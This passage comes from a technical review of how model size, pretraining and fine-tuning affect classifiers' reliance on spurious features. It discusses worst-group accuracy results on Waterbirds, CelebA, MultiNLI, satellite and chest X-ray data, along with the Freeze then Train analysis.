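On images, the larger networks gained less from the biased data. ConvNeXt-Large led the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by 5.8 points before fine-tuning and by 1.4 points after. On CelebA, ConvNeXt-XLarge scored 88.3% without any CelebA training, the same as the ResNet-50 scored after fine-tuning. ConvNeXt-XLarge can't have gained more than 3.9 points from fine-tuning, because no network scored above 92.2%.

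The networks in these comparisons also differ in architecture and pretraining data, and a network that starts with a high score has less room to improve. Even so, the comparisons provide no evidence that the larger networks learned more about birds or hair from the skewed images.

Among the language models, BERT-Large was 3.0 points below BERT-Base before fine-tuning and 2.8 points above it afterwards, so it gained more from the biased data. This is the best evidence that a larger model learns core features better during fine-tuning, but it comes from only one pair of models. DeBERTa-Large was already 3.3 points ahead of DeBERTa-Base before fine-tuning and was 2.5 points ahead afterwards, so its advantage predates fine-tuning.

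The larger language models also had a weaker representation of negation, the spurious feature, before fine-tuning. Worst-group accuracy at detecting negation at that stage was 69.9% for BERT-Base and 57.6% for BERT-Large, and 77.0% for the smaller DeBERTa model and 66.4% for the larger one. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI made negation easier to detect in all four models, so the larger ones did not learn to suppress it from that data.

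Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, tested a longer series of model sizes without fine-tuning. They froze 18 networks and trained only a linear classifier on the skewed Waterbirds training set. They trained without group labels but used WGA to choose the settings. The networks included RegNetYs, a family of convolutional networks, and some were pretrained on SWAG, a large collection of images labelled by their hashtags. The table gives WGA from the smallest to the largest size shown.

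| Family and sizes | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 50, 152 | 61.2%, 69.7%, 67.1% | – | – |
| RegNetY 16GF, 32GF, 128GF | 64.6%, 67.2%, – | 80.8%, 83.0%, 84.4% | 83.1%, 85.7%, 87.4% |
| ViT Base, Large, Huge | 65.3%, 66.7%, – | 74.9%, 78.9%, 82.1% | 77.8%, 87.1%, 90.1% |

Larger networks did better even though none of the feature extractors had trained on Waterbirds. The DINOv2 networks that Rammohan and colleagues tested had not trained on it either. The trend was much clearer after SWAG pretraining than after ImageNet pretraining. It also fits Pham and colleagues' finding that widening a ResNet-18 helped on Waterbirds only when each width was pretrained separately.

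Mehta and colleagues conclude that large vision transformers do better than large convolutional networks, but their results support this only for the Large and Huge transformers with both stages of pretraining. After SWAG alone, the convolutional network did better at all three sizes. A ranking of architectures on Waterbirds can therefore reflect how well each was pretrained, before any training on the biased data.

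### Networks with random initial weights

Training from random weights shows how much a network can learn from the biased data alone. The next table compares DFR WGA for feature extractors that were only pretrained, only trained on the biased data, or pretrained and then trained on the biased data. The image results come from Kirichenko and colleagues and the text results from Izmailov and colleagues.

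| Training of the feature extractor | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | MultiNLI, BERT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 88.7% | 73.1% | 37.4% |
| Biased data only | 53.9% | 85.0% | 45.4% |
| Both | 92.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% |

Pretraining supplies nearly all of the useful features on Waterbirds, while the biased data supplies most of them on CelebA. On MultiNLI, neither is enough alone, and pretraining seems to help mainly by giving the network a good starting point for learning the task. The same may be true of FMOW. Its satellite images look little like ImageNet photographs, yet a randomly initialized ResNet-50 scored about 16 points lower than a pretrained one.

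Without pretraining, BERT-Base also represented the spurious feature more clearly. Its worst-group accuracy at detecting negation was 94.9%, compared with 83.6% with pretraining, and its base worst-group accuracy was 26.0%.

A network can learn core features from biased data even if that data contains no minority examples. When Kirichenko and colleagues used minority examples only to retrain the last layer, worst-group accuracy with DFR was 89.0% on CelebA and 73.0% on MultiNLI, far higher than with pretraining only. On Waterbirds it was 89.9%, barely higher than with pretraining only.

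These experiments used one network size per dataset, so they show where the features come from but not whether larger networks learn more of them. CelebA would be a good dataset for testing this because a network can learn good features from it without pretraining.

### When fine-tuning damages core features

Fine-tuning on biased data can also make good pretrained features worse. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) argues that this depends on how noisy the core and spurious features are. Core noise is the part of the label that the core feature can't predict, for example because some labels are wrong. Spurious noise measures how loosely the spurious feature follows the label.

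They analyse a two-layer linear network with unlimited training data. The label is y = x₁β + ε_core, where x₁ is the core feature. In training, the spurious feature is x₂ = yγ + ε_spu, but at test time it is only the noise ε_spu. The two noise terms have variances η²_core and η²_spu. The lowest training loss comes from using both features, with a share

α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

of the weight on the core feature and the rest on the spurious one.

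If the network has learned a single combined feature, retraining the last layer can only rescale it. Restoring the full core signal requires multiplying that feature by 1/α, which also amplifies the spurious noise. If the spurious variance is four times the core variance, α is 0.8 and the multiplier is only 1.25. If the variances are reversed, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 5.

For networks with several features, Ye and colleagues proved two results about the test error after last-layer retraining:

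- **If core noise is lower than spurious noise**, the error approaches at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spu times the lowest possible error. This is always less than double.
- **If core noise is higher**, the error approaches at least 1 + κη²_core/(2η²_spu) times the lowest possible error. The factor κ is at most 1 and depends on the data and the learned weights.

These results compare fine-tuned features with the best possible ones, not with the pretrained ones, so they don't prove that fine-tuning damages the features. Ye and colleagues tested whether it does by flipping some of the labels and measuring the worst-group accuracy of ImageNet-pretrained networks after last-layer retraining, with and without ERM fine-tuning.

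On Waterbirds, where the background doesn't match the label in 5% of images, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 raised accuracy by 1.8 points with no flipped labels and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% flipped. Fine-tuning became harmful when 6% of labels were flipped, just above the 5% background mismatch rate. On Dominoes images, where cars or trucks are the core feature and digits are the spurious one, the effect of fine-tuning a ResNet-18 ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12 points.

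The same threshold did not hold on CelebA. Ye and colleagues altered the dataset so that gender did not match the label in about 6% of examples. Fine-tuning helped by 2.5 points with no labels flipped, and still helped by 0.5 points even with 10% flipped. Hair colour may benefit more from fine-tuning because ImageNet features represent it less well.

Their remedy, Freeze then Train, protects some of the pretrained features:

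1. Run the training images through the pretrained network and find the directions in which the embeddings vary most, without using labels. Freeze these features.
2. Train a second copy of the network by ERM to supply the remaining features, with a last layer that uses both sets.
3. Retrain the last layer on held-out data in which the spurious correlation is absent.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining. The groups are defined by background alone, so the scores can't be compared with other worst-group accuracy figures.

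| Labels flipped | All features fine-tuned | One quarter frozen | All features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

Label noise barely affected the frozen features, which did better than the fully fine-tuned ones once 6% of the labels were wrong. Fine-tuning on noisy data might therefore do more harm to a larger network with better pretrained features, but Ye and colleagues did not compare sizes. Their remedy also depends on good pretrained features, and they warn that it may do no better than ERM if unsupervised methods can't extract the core feature.

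### Pretrained features and ordinary training

A network that learned good core features in pretraining may still rely on spurious ones. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps networks handle unfamiliar inputs but does not correct biases in the training data.

They proved a version of this for logistic regression. If the training inputs vary in only some directions, gradient descent ends at the weights

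ŵ = w\* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to all the training inputs),

where w\* depends only on the training data and w_init is the starting point. Pretraining can change w_init, so it affects how the model treats new kinds of input. It can't affect inputs that vary only in the directions the training data covers, such as familiar birds on familiar backgrounds in unusual combinations. The proof assumes that the training loss has a minimum, which rules out data that the classifier can separate perfectly. It therefore doesn't cover the overparameterized models in the argument about memorization.

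Cohen-Wang and colleagues used networks trained from scratch to predict worst-group accuracy from average accuracy, then measured how far a pretrained network exceeded that prediction. A CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on CelebA exceeded it very little. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network on just 64 images, in which each real photograph had a copy with edited hair colour, gave it high average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy well above the prediction.

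They conclude that larger models or more pretraining data alone can't overcome dataset bias. The CelebA test used only one pretrained network, so it is weak evidence about size. It also doesn't contradict the Waterbirds results, because their measure leaves out any improvement in worst-group accuracy that comes with higher average accuracy.

Models can also carry over spurious features from pretraining. *SpurLens* trained linear classifiers on embeddings from the image encoder of Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model. The classifiers did worse when a spurious cue was absent, and their performance dropped about as much as the full model's, even though their training set excluded the images with the strongest and weakest cues.

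### Satellite and medical images

On FMOW, a network must handle both newer images and poorly represented regions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining and DFR each raised worst-region accuracy above the level predicted from average accuracy, and that combining them helped most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images. Pretraining may therefore have helped mainly with the newer images and DFR with the regional imbalance, so a pretrained network's better accuracy on FMOW does not necessarily mean it has less regional bias.

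*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that frozen features can limit reliance on a shortcut, in this case chest drains. The study froze a ResNet-50 from MedCLIP, a model pretrained on other chest X-ray collections, and trained linear classifiers on its features to detect collapsed lungs. The AUC was 84.0% for images with a drain and 81.2% for those without. An earlier DenseNet-121 cited in the paper, trained on the same dataset as the classifiers, had AUCs of 94.0% with a drain and 77.0% without.

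The smaller gap may mean that the DenseNet learned from the biased data to rely on drains. But the networks and drain labels differ. Pedersen and colleagues also found that automatic labels had missed a drain in three of the five images they inspected. MedCLIP's pretraining images closely resemble the test images, so the result doesn't show how well features transfer from ordinary photographs.

Models pretrained on medical images can also encode which hospital an image came from. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment with UNI, a model pretrained on tissue images. Adjusting its frozen features to hide the hospital lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 94.8% to 57.9%, but the AUC for detecting disease only from 98.2% to 96.1%. The disease classifier therefore needed little of the hospital information. None of these satellite and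 medical experiments compared network sizes, so they don't show whether larger networks keep their advantage on images unlike those used in pretraining.
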